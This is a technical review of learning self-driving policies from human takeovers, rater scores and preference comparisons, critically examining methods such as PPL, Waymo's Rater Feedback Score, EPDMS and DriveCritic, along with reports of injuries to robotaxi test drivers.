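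The PPL method predicts where the car will go in the next second if the policy keeps repeating its current action. It shows the predicted path to the person, who takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road. PPL treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the policy's, and applies this preference to the next four predicted positions as well, which cover 0.4 seconds. Training combines plain copying of the person's actions with a preference loss similar to DPO's.

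In the main comparison, real people supervised the policies in MetaDrive. Each method that used takeovers had 10,000 steps of driving in total, while plain copying had 20,000 steps of human driving.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 20,000 | 0% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| Proxy Value Propagation, an earlier takeover method | 4,900 | 46% |
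| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| Human driver | – | 95% |

PPL needed less than half as much human driving as HACO and succeeded about seven times as often. Since Peng and Zhou worked on both methods, they had little reason to make HACO look bad. HACO may need longer training, but a method that requires a person to watch throughout should learn quickly.

The preferences can't replace copying. In another test, where a trained program took the person's place, the full method succeeded in 81 percent of drives, compared with 42 percent for copying alone and 4 percent for preferences alone.

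It is tempting to extend each takeover much further than 0.4 seconds. Cai and colleagues prove a limit that explains why this eventually backfires. When training applies the preference loss gently enough, the gap between the person's performance and the policy's is at most proportional to

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the error left after training, δ_pref measures how wrong the preferences are, and δ_dist measures how much the positions in the preference data differ from those the policy reaches when it drives alone. Predicting further ahead covers more of those positions, so δ_dist falls. But δ_pref rises, because the person's action suits the moment when they took over. Steering left is correct for the first half-second of passing a van, but three seconds later it may put the car off the road. In the tests, performance improved as the researchers went from two predicted positions to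 four, but with more positions it levelled off and then got worse.

PPL assumes that the person always knows the best response and carries it out correctly. All of its tests were in simulation, where doing so is easier than in traffic.

### When drivers take over late

HG-DAgger, HACO and PPL all depend on a driver who reacts quickly. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks in which people can't recognise and respond to danger fast enough.

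The car can also learn the wrong thing from a late correction. If it drifts for three seconds and the driver takes over just before it hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid a tree at very close range, but not how to stop drifting. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the effect of late corrections using HG-DAgger and a simulated humanoid robot, with a program as the expert so that they could control the delay. With the same amount of expert data, the robot's runs failed about three times as often after late takeovers as after prompt ones. A walking robot isn't a car, but the test isolates the effect of delay because nothing else changed.

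They propose a simple model of the driver. Every action of the policy has a cost, and the driver keeps a running total over the last *w* steps. The driver takes over when

c(t − w) + … + c(t) > α

An attentive driver has a low tolerance, α, and a distracted driver has a high one. Suppose the car is drifting and each step adds 0.1 to the total cost. A driver with an α of 1 takes over at the eleventh step, and one with an α of 2.5 at the twenty-sixth. If *w* is 30, a driver with an α of 4 never takes over, because the total levels off at about 3.

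Nobody knows the true costs, so a network has to learn them from comparisons. If a driver with a tolerance of 3 took over, the driving just before must have had a cost above 3. If a driver with a tolerance of 2 left the car alone in another recording, that driving had a cost of at most 2, so it was better. If instead the driver who took over had a tolerance of 2 and the one who didn't had a tolerance of 3, either cost could be higher, so the method makes no comparison. Over many comparisons, the network can separate harmful actions from harmless ones that happened shortly before a takeover, because the harmless ones also appear in recordings without takeovers.

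With comparisons alone, the network could learn unrealistic costs, so Zhu and colleagues also added random changes to the experts' actions and trained the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the change. They then trained the policy to copy expert actions where they existed and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere.

The method requires a measure of how late each takeover was, so the researchers asked their human experts to grade this from 1 to 4. Grade 1 meant that the policy had made a minor mistake; 2, that it would crash within ten steps, miss a clear opportunity or slow down substantially; 3, that it needed help immediately; and 4, that it had crashed or was beyond saving.

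They tested it on a four-lane highway, a roundabout and a left turn across traffic in highway-env, a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. A run failed if the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle.

| Task | HG-DAgger, failed runs | Preference learning, failed runs | Zhu and colleagues, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 83% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 32% | 24% |
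| Left turn | 45% | 46% | 40% |

For preference learning, people compared pairs of short recordings and said which was better. They judged 2,200 pairs for the highway, 800 for the roundabout and 1,000 for the left turn, to match the number of takeovers. This method also trained on the takeovers. On the highway, adding the 2,200 comparisons barely improved on HG-DAgger, while grading the takeovers cut failures by more than half.

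The gain is much less certain for the left turn, where the difference only slightly exceeds the usual variation in results. The simulated cars there often crash into each other and block the junction, which makes the task hard for any policy. Zhu and colleagues also gave their method extra recordings of the policy driving unsupervised, in which every crash was automatically graded 4. Without these recordings, its highway failure rate was 50 percent, still much better than the alternatives.

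The grades themselves matter, since highway failures rose from 34 to 58 percent when the researchers replaced them with the delay they had asked the experts to aim for. A company can ask its test drivers one question after each takeover or let them grade the recordings at the end of the day, but most customers probably won't grade their takeovers.

### Needless and missing takeovers

Drivers also take over when the software's plan was good. A nervous driver may brake whenever the car pulls out to pass a van, even when the gap is large. If engineers train the policy to copy the braking, it learns to abandon a manoeuvre that would have worked, and it learns this faster if they also penalise pulling out. One needless takeover does little harm, but thousands could produce a car that waits behind every van.

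A missing takeover is harder to deal with because it leaves nothing in the log. The driver may not have noticed the mistake, or may have expected the car to correct it. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, experts sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the policy would recover. People have more reason to wait as a policy improves, so takeovers may become a less reliable signal of mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

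Treating driving without a takeover as good driving is therefore risky. Expert Intervention Learning, a method from 2020, does this by labeling the moments just before a takeover as bad and other moments as good. In the highway test by Zhu and colleagues, its policy drove faster than the other methods' policies but failed in every run. They blame the delays, which caused the method to label some early mistakes as good driving. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, the same method succeeded in 1 percent of test drives. It would also label mistakes that a driver never notices as good driving.

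### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues deal with late and needless takeovers together, using their 11,162 recordings from real cars. They give the model a better path to copy for the seconds before a takeover.

The driving model plans 32 possible paths, each six seconds long, and makes new plans ten times a second. If the driver takes control three seconds after the model makes a plan, the recorded path for those six seconds contains three seconds of the software's driving, which may include the mistake, and three seconds of the driver's correction. A model that copies the whole path learns to make the mistake and then correct it.

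To get earlier corrections, the researchers shift the recording in time:

new path(s) = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

In this formula, p(s) is the car's recorded position *s* seconds from now and Δ is the shift. Subtracting p(Δ) makes the new path start at the car's current position. The method uses five shifts, from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. With the longest shift, braking recorded three seconds from now appears half a second from now. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the correction starts about 35 metres earlier, which is more than the 25 metres or so that a car braking at 3.8 m/s² needs to stop from this speed.

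Some of the shifted paths make no sense. A right turn that starts 35 metres early goes over the kerb, and in two of the four examples Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted paths leave the drivable area. Ren and colleagues reject a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees. This test is so loose that a car travelling at 50 km/h could get a path that starts at 32 km/h, which is physically impossible.

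The shifted paths are only proposals. To the five shifted paths and the original recording, the researchers add the 32 paths from the model and three random variations of each, which stretch or shrink the path along and across the road. A second network, the scorer, then rates the 134 candidates for each moment.

The scorer trains on two kinds of information. In ordinary driving, and after a takeover, it learns to give its highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, this objective has only a tenth of its usual weight, and training adds a penalty:

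log(1 + e^(r − m))

Here *r* is the score of the recorded path and *m* is an average of the other candidates' scores, weighted toward the highest. If *r* is 2 points above *m*, the penalty is 2.13, and if it is 2 points below, the penalty is 0.13. This trains the scorer to rate the recorded path lower relative to the others, because a path containing a takeover was probably not the best one available.

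Ren and colleagues call this unpaired feedback because it doesn't claim that any particular alternative was better. This caution is justified because nobody knows how the plan that the driver interrupted would have ended. The assumption that a better path existed holds for both kinds of bad takeover. If the driver reacted late, an earlier correction would have been better than the recorded path, and if the driver had no reason to take over, the model's own plan would have been better. The assumption is wrong when the driver responded promptly and well, because then the recorded path deserves a high score.

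To limit the damage from such errors, the researchers replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another candidate scored at least 0.1 higher. This replaced about 34 percent of the paths in that period. They then trained only the planning part of the driving model on the revised data. The car doesn't need the scorer when it drives.

They tested the result in simulators built from recordings of other takeovers. The published percentages imply these numbers of scenes:

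| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct copying | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenes | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

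Directly copying the takeover recordings helped overall, so even imperfect takeovers are useful. The new method passed another 37 scenes. In one of them, a pedestrian walks into the car's path. The deployed model braked at no more than 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier and harder, at up to 3.8 m/s², and nearly stopped.

The third row shows results for the stopped-van problem. The new method still failed about half of these 49 scenes, and its gain comes from only five of them. Direct copying did worse than the deployed model by only one scene.

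Ren and colleagues also trained a version of the scorer on preference pairs, with the recorded takeover path as the better one in each pair. The resulting driving model passed 76 percent of scenes, compared with 81 percent for unpaired feedback in the same test. This fits the argument that takeover recordings are often poor examples to follow.

Some of the other results are harder to explain. The method passed 75.3 percent of scenes with one shift of 0.5 seconds, 75.9 percent with three shifts and 81.5 percent with five. The last two shifts may matter that much, since they allow the earliest corrections. But increasing the random variations from three to five per path lowered the success rate to 78.6 percent, so the method seems sensitive to its settings. The researchers compared these settings on the same scenes they used for the main result. If they chose the best settings this way, 81.60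 percent is probably a little optimistic.

In the simulation, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and don't react when the retrained model brakes earlier or pulls out, so the model could look worse or better than it is.

A run counts as a success if it passes automated checks. Ren and colleagues list checks for valid output and for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, but none for whether the car followed its route, although navigation was the most common problem in the takeover logs. A car that waited behind the van until the recording ended would pass these checks. The researchers report no road test, so it isn't known whether drivers of the retrained cars would take over less often.

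### Other ways to use takeovers

Much of the related work uses takeovers from simulation. TakeAD (Ren and colleagues, 2026) collects takeovers from a program with access to the exact state of the simulated world, then builds preference pairs from a limited set of paths and control actions. The program isn't subject to distraction, so the data don't have the flaws of human takeovers, but they also contain no human judgement. Calling them expert takeovers can hide this.

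*TakeVLA* (2026) adds language supervision for the moments before a takeover, then applies reinforcement learning in generated versions of the scenes. The language could in principle explain why the driver took over, which a takeover log doesn't record. *CoReVLA* (2025) collects takeovers from human drivers in a simulator. This is a reasonable compromise because people can make dangerous mistakes there without hurting anyone, although they may drive differently as a result.

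Other researchers use takeovers mainly to find difficult scenes. DRARL looks for the likely reason for the takeover and trains the policy in similar simulated scenes. World Engine (2026) generates dangerous interactions from fleet recordings and, according to Ren and colleagues, has improved driving in road tests. The quality of the driver's response matters less with these methods, because the policy doesn't learn mainly from the correction. But the rewards then have to define good driving, so these methods have all the problems of reward formulas.

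*Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (2026), by Haohan Yang and colleagues, is part of the same effort to keep improving a car after its release. Ren and colleagues cite it for the idea that takeover records let a model learn from its own experience on the road. The main advantage of real records over simulated takeovers is that they show mistakes the released software made on streets where customers drive.

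A company with test drivers could combine these approaches. It could copy prompt corrections, shift late ones earlier in time, and use doubtful takeovers only to find scenes for simulation. It would first have to sort the takeovers, and collecting grades like those Zhu and colleagues used would be an easy way to start.

### The people behind the wheel

Supervising a car is more tiring than driving in one respect, because the person has to stay ready for something that rarely happens. Li and colleagues warn that constant demands on a supervisor lead to wrong or delayed feedback, which is one reason they designed HACO to reduce takeovers during training. PPL also helps by showing the policy's predicted path, so the person doesn't have to guess what the car will do next. Neither measure solves the problem of customers who look at their phones instead of supervising.

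Test drivers can be hurt on the job. TechCrunch examined injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator, about test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the reports describe at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that the injuries include whiplash, sprains and back pain. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* attributes 11 of the 2025 injuries to Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo.

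In one case, a Waymo car braked so hard after detecting children ahead that the test driver missed 175 days of work. In another, the car apparently reversed without warning, and the spinning steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their test cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often for things that weren't there. Zoox had recalled its cars in 2025 over abrupt braking and says it has fixed that fault.

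The articles don't give the test drivers' hours, so we can't tell from the figures whether the job is more dangerous than other driving work. The articles do show that takeover data can miss some failures. A driver can take over when a car drifts towards the kerb, but half a second of violent braking is over before they can respond. Keeping a hand near the wheel makes a takeover faster, but puts the hand in the way if the wheel spins. So as well as studying takeovers, a company has to search its recordings for harsh braking and ask its drivers what happened.

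## Asking people to rate a car's choices

Raters can compare several of a car's possible choices, including dangerous ones, whereas a takeover by the driver doesn't show how good the alternatives were. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset is a useful example because Xu and colleagues describe the whole process, from finding the scenes to calculating a score.

The dataset has 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each. The 2,037 recordings for training have no ratings. Waymo has published ratings for another 479 and keeps the ratings for the other 1,505 private to test the models researchers submit. Some of the recordings show a person driving and others show Waymo's software, so a model that copies them isn't learning only from people.

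### Finding scenes worth rating

Raters' time is expensive, and most driving gives them nothing to decide. Xu and colleagues therefore search the logs for difficult scenes and sort them into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists and debris on the road. Software has already labelled the vehicles, people and lanes in each recording, so they can search for specific events, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, an oncoming vehicle cutting across the car's path, or overtaking on a narrow road. The search for overtaking would find the scene with the stopped van. For one category, they use Google's Gemini model to look for unusual objects.

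Together, the search and the human review that followed kept about 0.03 percent of the 6.4 million miles. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for its 2025 research challenge, gives 0.003 percent, but the mileages in the paper support the higher figure.

The 0.03 percent is the share of driving that passed the search, which isn't quite the share that is difficult. The reviewers saw only the scenes the software had picked out, so they could remove ordinary ones but couldn't recover difficult ones it had missed. The search probably tends to miss hazards that the labelling software fails to recognise, and these are probably among the hardest for a car to handle.

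### Choosing the moment and the paths

A labeller first watches the whole recording to understand what happens and what the car should do. They then choose the critical moment, which is the earliest frame in which the cameras clearly show the problem, and write down their reason.

The instructions also call for a frame in which the car has already started to respond, for example by braking. Xu and colleagues say this avoids a bias from the car's past motion, but it may introduce another, because models tested on the dataset can use the car's movements over the previous four seconds. If the car has begun to brake, those movements reveal part of the answer, and a model can do well without detecting why the car braked.

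Next, a model that predicts traffic movements generates up to 64 possible trajectories. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then samples across each group from left to right, which usually leaves fewer than 12. The labeller picks three. At least one must show good driving, and the other two should show different behaviour that may be worse.

Using a prediction model to generate the options is an easy way to get variety, but the raters can't add options of their own. If the best response is to reverse and let an ambulance through, and the model never generates that option, nobody will rate it. Prediction models are probably most likely to miss the best response in unusual scenes, which are the kind this dataset contains.

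### Ten points minus deductions

Each trajectory starts with 10 points, and the rater takes points off for faults:

| Criterion | Examples of faults | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision, near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, changing lanes for no reason | 1 |

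Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory. But under these deductions, a trajectory whose only fault is a safety fault gets 8. Since collisions and near misses are both safety faults, a car that hits someone could in principle get the same score as one that brakes unnecessarily and hesitates. A car that reacts late and crashes would get 6 and still count as safe.

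Raters may deduct more only when a trajectory has several faults at once, to reflect how serious they are together. The rubric has no larger deduction for a single very serious fault. Squeezing past the van in front of an oncoming car is unsafe and probably illegal, so the fixed deductions give it 6. It scores 1 only if the rater chooses to deduct another five points.

In practice, raters probably don't give crashes an 8. Many of the lowest-ranked trajectories in the dataset scored below 6, and a crash usually involves more than one fault. But the most important judgement in the process is then left to discretion, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how raters should use it. A simple fix would be to cap the score of any trajectory with a serious collision at 1 or 2.

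### Judging with hindsight

The raters see the whole 20 seconds, with the camera images, the map and every labelled road user. They can move forward in time to check how each trajectory fits with what the other road users did next, which is information the car did not have when it had to decide.

Hindsight can make the raters too generous or too strict. In one trajectory, the car might pull out to pass a van that hides the road ahead. This is reckless, but it looks quick and harmless if the recording shows that nobody was coming. In another, the car might slow down for a child at the kerb who then stays there. The rubric lets raters deduct a point for overreacting to an irrelevant road user, although there was no way to tell beforehand that the child would stay.

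Recorded traffic can't react to a new trajectory, so a reasonable pass can look like a collision even if the oncoming driver would have slowed down.

Luck matters less when there are many similar scenes. If pulling out blind goes wrong once in 20 attempts, about one rating in 20 will be low. But the low ratings also have to be low enough. Suppose a successful pass gets 10 and waiting gets 9, because the raters find it slightly hesitant. If a crash costs the standard 2 points and happens with probability *p*, the average rating for passing is

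10(1 − p) + 8p = 10 − 2p

This is higher than 9 whenever *p* is below one half. Even if the raters give every crash a 0, the average is 10 − 10*p*, and passing still averages higher than waiting if fewer than one attempt in ten ends in a crash. A scale from 0 to 10 is too short to express how much worse a crash is than a brief delay. So a company that trains a model to earn the highest average rating needs a separate penalty for crashes.

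Waymo could reduce the hindsight problem by stopping the recording at the critical moment, asking raters for a score, and then showing the rest and asking again. The difference between the two scores would also measure how much hindsight affects the ratings.

### Whether raters agree

Xu and colleagues describe the raters as trained experts, but they don't report how many people rated each trajectory or how closely two raters agreed. Raters are bound to disagree sometimes, because two sensible people can differ on whether a car hesitated or was being careful.

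Errors in the ratings matter most when researchers compare models with similar scores. Waymo is still accepting models in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, although it isn't running a formal competition this year. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the ten best published results on the private test, including 7.84 for SimWAM and 7.856 for FROST-Drive. If each rating were off by about one point at random, the average over 1,505 scenes would be off by about 0.03, nearly twice the gap between these models. Some of that error cancels out when both models follow the same rated trajectory. But a preference the raters share, such as one for very cautious driving, wouldn't average out however many scenes they rated.

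A second person could rate a few hundred of the scenes, which would take little work compared with collecting the data. Until someone does this, small differences on the leaderboard don't show which model people would prefer.

### Turning ratings into a score

A new model will rarely plan exactly one of the three rated trajectories, so Waymo needs a rule for everything else. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares the plan with each rated trajectory at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. At each moment, it divides the sideways error and the lengthwise error by a tolerance and takes the larger result:

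d = max(Δ_lat / τ_lat, Δ_lng / τ_lng)

Here Δ_lat and Δ_lng are the errors in metres, and τ_lat and τ_lng are the tolerances. If the raters gave the trajectory a score of *s*, the plan gets

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

A plan within both tolerances has a *d* of at most 1 and keeps the full rating. Beyond that, the score falls quickly, to a tenth of the rating at twice the tolerance. The tolerances depend on the rated trajectory's speed at the start:

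| Starting speed | Sideways, 3 s | Lengthwise, 3 s | Sideways, 5 s | Lengthwise, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 0.9 m | 3.6 m |
| 6.2 m/s | 0.75 m | 3.0 m | 1.35 m | 5.4 m |
| 11 m/s or more | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

Suppose a rated trajectory has a score of 8 and starts at more than 11 metres per second. A model's plan is 1.5 metres to one side of it after 3 seconds but within the limits after 5 seconds, and no other rated trajectory gives a higher result. After 3 seconds *d* is 1.5, so the score is 8 × 0.1^0.5, or about 2.5. After 5 seconds the score is 8. The average of the two scores is about 5.3.

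The rule is strict when a car starts from rest. Suppose the best trajectory, rated 10, accelerates immediately at 2 m/s². A plan that starts half a second later but is otherwise identical is 2.75 metres behind after 3 seconds and 4.75 metres behind after 5. It scores 4.2 and 4.8 at those times, an average of 4.5, even though most passengers wouldn't notice the delay. With only three rated trajectories, RFS often penalizes reasonable alternatives, which it was designed to avoid.

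Xu and colleagues also describe the rule differently from Waymo's challenge page. In the paper, a plan gets the highest score it earns against any of the three trajectories, while the page uses only the closest trajectory. If a plan is within the limits of both a trajectory rated 10 and one rated 5 but is closer to the second, it gets 10 under the paper's rule and 5 under the page's. To get an overall score, Waymo averages the scores within each of the 11 categories and then averages the categories, so a bad result in a small category lowers the overall score as much as one in a large category.

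### The floor of 4

RFS also has a minimum of 4. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, all three rated trajectories turn left and the model turns right, but it still gets 4. The minimum exists because a plan that differs from all three rated trajectories isn't necessarily bad. The raters never saw it, and a score near zero would imply that they had judged it bad.

But because of the floor, the score doesn't show how bad the worst plans are. The paper's formula raises every result below 4 to 4, so a plan that copies a trajectory rated 1 scores the same as a wrong turn on an empty road. The challenge page describes the floor as applying only to plans outside the tolerances. Under that version, a plan that closely follows the trajectory rated 1 gets 1, while an even more dangerous plan that resembles none of the three rated trajectories gets 4.

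The floor also makes an average difficult to interpret. A model with an RFS of 7.8 could have scored about 7.8 in every scene, or it could have scored 10 in 63 percent of scenes and the minimum in the rest. The first model would be mediocre but predictable, while the second might be unusable. Waymo could help by publishing the share of scenes in which each model gets the minimum score.

Researchers apply the floor in different ways. *NTR* (2026) applies it separately at 3 and 5 seconds, which would raise the 5.3 in the earlier example to 6.0. *SUV* (2026) applies it when no single rated trajectory is within the limits at both moments. Waymo's server calculates the official test results, so this doesn't affect the leaderboard, but scores that researchers calculate themselves on the 479 public scenes may not be comparable. Guan and colleagues recommend comparing results only when the test procedures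 match.

### Whether RFS measures good driving

Xu and colleagues plotted RFS against average displacement error (ADE) for 19 submitted models and found only a mild relationship, for which they give no coefficient. WayNet had one of the lowest errors, at 2.8 metres, but a lower RFS than most of the others. HMVLM had a fairly high error but one of the best scores. The leaderboard measures ADE from the highest-rated trajectory, not from what the recorded driver did, so even with this better reference, average distance is a poor guide to how raters would score a plan.

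This shows that the two measures differ, but not that RFS is better. As a check, Xu and colleagues changed a simple model in three ways that ought to help in difficult scenes. Its RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on the new dataset, to 7.30 with more cameras, and to 7.39 when it generated several plans instead of one. These gains are reassuring but weak evidence for RFS, because they assumed that each change would make the model drive better.

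Xu and colleagues report a stronger test in a supplement. They had a simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, then scored each drive on collisions, progress, leaving the road and similar outcomes. RFS agreed with the simulator scores on the best trajectory 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for ADE. A random choice among the three trajectories would agree about a third of the time. The test also partly addresses the worry about hindsight, because a trajectory that looked good only because of how the recorded traffic moved could fail when traffic reacts.

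They don't report how many scenes they tested. Because the simulated car followed the rated trajectories exactly, the test mostly checks the raters' judgement. It provides little evidence about the tolerances, the floor, or the scores given to plans between the rated ones.

### Scoring by rules

The main alternative is to calculate a score from rules. NAVSIM's PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score) does this using the recorded positions of other road users. Its extended version, EPDMS, adds more checks, including one for traffic lights and one for staying in lane. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, give the formula for EPDMS as

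(product of the penalty scores) × (weighted average of the quality scores)

The four penalty scores cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. The formula multiplies them, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. The average covers time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two measures of comfort.

Lane keeping scores 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise. Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a rule-based planner would cover, up to a maximum of 1.

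Suppose one plan moves partly out of its lane to pass a stopped van, and another stays in lane but makes only three quarters of the progress. Both get full marks for everything else. If the five quality scores had equal weights, the first plan would get 0.80 and the second 0.95. Most people would probably prefer the first plan if the road was clear, but the formula penalizes leaving the lane whatever the reason.

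Song and colleagues checked how human drivers score on these rules. Trained drivers made the recordings in NAVSIM, so their scores should be close to perfect. In the test recordings, they averaged only 0.87 for both lane keeping and progress, and 0.90 overall. Song and colleagues found that drivers in the low-scoring scenes had often moved over or slowed down for good reasons.

### Comparing people with automatic judges

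To measure this disagreement, Song and colleagues built a dataset of trajectory pairs. Each pair contains the path that the human driver took and an alternative from a fixed library. They chose pairs in which lane keeping or progress would decide the EPDMS result:

- In 663 of the test pairs, one path stayed in lane and the other left it but made much more progress. The human path was sometimes one and sometimes the other, so that a judge couldn't succeed by always choosing the path that left the lane.
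- In the other 503 test pairs, the human path made little progress and the alternative made at least 0.2 more on the progress score. Both had perfect scores for everything else.

In Song and colleagues' study, the main author, who has more than five years of research experience in self-driving, judged all 1,166 test pairs. Using one judge keeps the standard consistent, but nobody can tell how often a second expert would agree with him. The team also dropped pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, which removed the cases where people would disagree most.

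They then trained a vision-language model with seven billion parameters to choose between the two paths. It sees images from three cameras, a map with both paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for lane keeping and progress. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the author, with one comparison added from the published counts:

| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
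| The same vision-language model before training | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| A simpler image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic, the trained vision-language model | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human driver's path | 78.2% |

The poor figure for EPDMS applies only to pairs that Song and colleagues chose because the rules were likely to fail on them. In the 503 pairs that differed only in progress, EPDMS necessarily scored the faster path higher. The author preferred the slower, human path in 304 of them, so EPDMS could match his choice in at most 40 percent. On ordinary pairs, such as a normal drive and a crash, its scores would match people's choices far more often.

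The test may also be unfair to the standard version of EPDMS. As *SUV* explains, that version drops a penalty if the human driver in the recording would have received it too. If the driver left the lane to pass a van, a model loses no points for leaving it too. Song and colleagues don't seem to have applied this exception, because with it no human driver could lose points for lane keeping. The exception would remove many of the disagreements in the first group of pairs, but a model that safely passes the van would still lose points if the recorded driver had waited.

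DriveCritic's 76 percent is a real improvement over the untrained model, but a judge that always chose the human driver's path would score slightly higher. DriveCritic isn't told which path is the human one, and a judge that always chose the human path would be useless for comparing two new plans. But the comparison shows how much a judge could gain by learning to recognise human-looking paths. DriveCritic also changed its answer in about 18 percent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. It takes no video as input, so it can misread a changing traffic light.

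Although the training data are called "preferences", no person judged any of the training pairs individually. Song and colleagues assumed that the human path was better in 2,626 of the 4,564 pairs. GPT-5 judged which path was better in the other 1,938, using instructions based on the author's guidelines. It agreed with him on 82 percent of the test pairs of that kind, so roughly one in five of its training labels may be wrong by his standard.

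Song and colleagues compared pairs of paths because there is no accepted way to score small trade-offs. They object that it isn't clear how a 7 differs from an 8 in Waymo's ratings. Waymo now explains in its rubric how points are assigned, but an 8 can still mean either one dangerous act or two minor annoyances. Comparing two paths is easier than scoring them, but unlike Waymo's scores, a comparison doesn't show whether both are bad.

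### What ratings and rules can each measure

People can judge hazards that don't fit any formula. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds on the road. Software needs each object's position and path to calculate the time to collision, but a flock has no clear outline. People can also recognise when a normally bad action is right, such as driving partly off the road to avoid a crash, which PDMS would penalise heavily. These examples are convincing, though Waymo is promoting its own measure.

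Raters can also judge how the car's driving affects other people. They can notice that it gave way a little too late or edged towards a pedestrian who was already nervous, even if it broke no rule.

Rule-based checks are better than RFS at judging geometry. RFS checks a plan only at 3 and 5 seconds and allows some error at both. Suppose a rated trajectory passes a van at 12 metres per second with 60 centimetres to spare, and is beside it after 3 seconds. A plan that is 80 centimetres closer hits the van, but it is within the one-metre tolerance and gets the full rating. A rule-based check finds the overlap and gives the plan zero. It can also find a collision after 4 seconds, which RFS would miss if the plan was close to the rated trajectory at both of its checks.

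A rule can score millions of new plans overnight, and it scores the same plan the same way every time. If the rule is wrong, engineers can find and debate the faulty line. People's ratings cover only a few paths in each scene, and a new model may plan one that no rater considered. Rules also have the problem of hindsight, though, because NAVSIM's rules check plans against what the recorded traffic did next.

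Engineers should use rules to reject plans that hit something or leave the road for no good reason, then ask people to compare the rest. They should also show raters a sample of the rejected plans. If raters often prefer a rejected plan, as they might when a car drives onto the verge to avoid a falling scooter, the rule that rejected it needs an exception.

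## Training on preferences

Engineers can use ratings and comparisons to train a model that predicts people's judgements, then use its predictions as the reward when training a driving policy with reinforcement learning. They can also adjust the policy directly, without a reward model, making it more likely to plan the preferred trajectory in a comparison and less likely to plan the rejected one. Either way, the policy learns the preferences in its training data, which in driving research often come from a formula or another model instead of a person.

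### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model takes a scene and a trajectory and returns a number. To train one on comparisons, engineers usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by comparing two at a time. The probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

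P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If waiting behind a stopped van has a reward of 2 and squeezing past it has a reward of 0, raters should choose waiting 88 percent of the time. If the rewards are equal, raters should choose each option half the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

These rewards reflect how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. Suppose raters always prefer a smooth pass to a slightly jerky one, and always prefer braking to hitting a pedestrian. Both preferences are unanimous, so the comparisons don't train the model to put a larger reward gap between the second pair than the first. A company that trains a car on such a reward needs a separate penalty for crashes, as it does with ratings out of ten.

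People also get tired of comparing trajectories, so it helps to ask only useful questions. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed a way to choose these questions in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and its distance from other cars, and that only the weights are unknown. The software starts with many possible sets of weights, and each answer makes some sets more plausible and others less.

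The software picks the next two trajectories to compare so that either answer would rule out as many sets of weights as possible. If nearly all the remaining sets score A higher, the answer is unlikely to rule out many. If half of them score A higher, either answer removes about half. Ten questions like this could reduce 1,000 sets to one if people never made mistakes. Because people do make mistakes, the method only lowers the probability of the sets that disagree with an answer.

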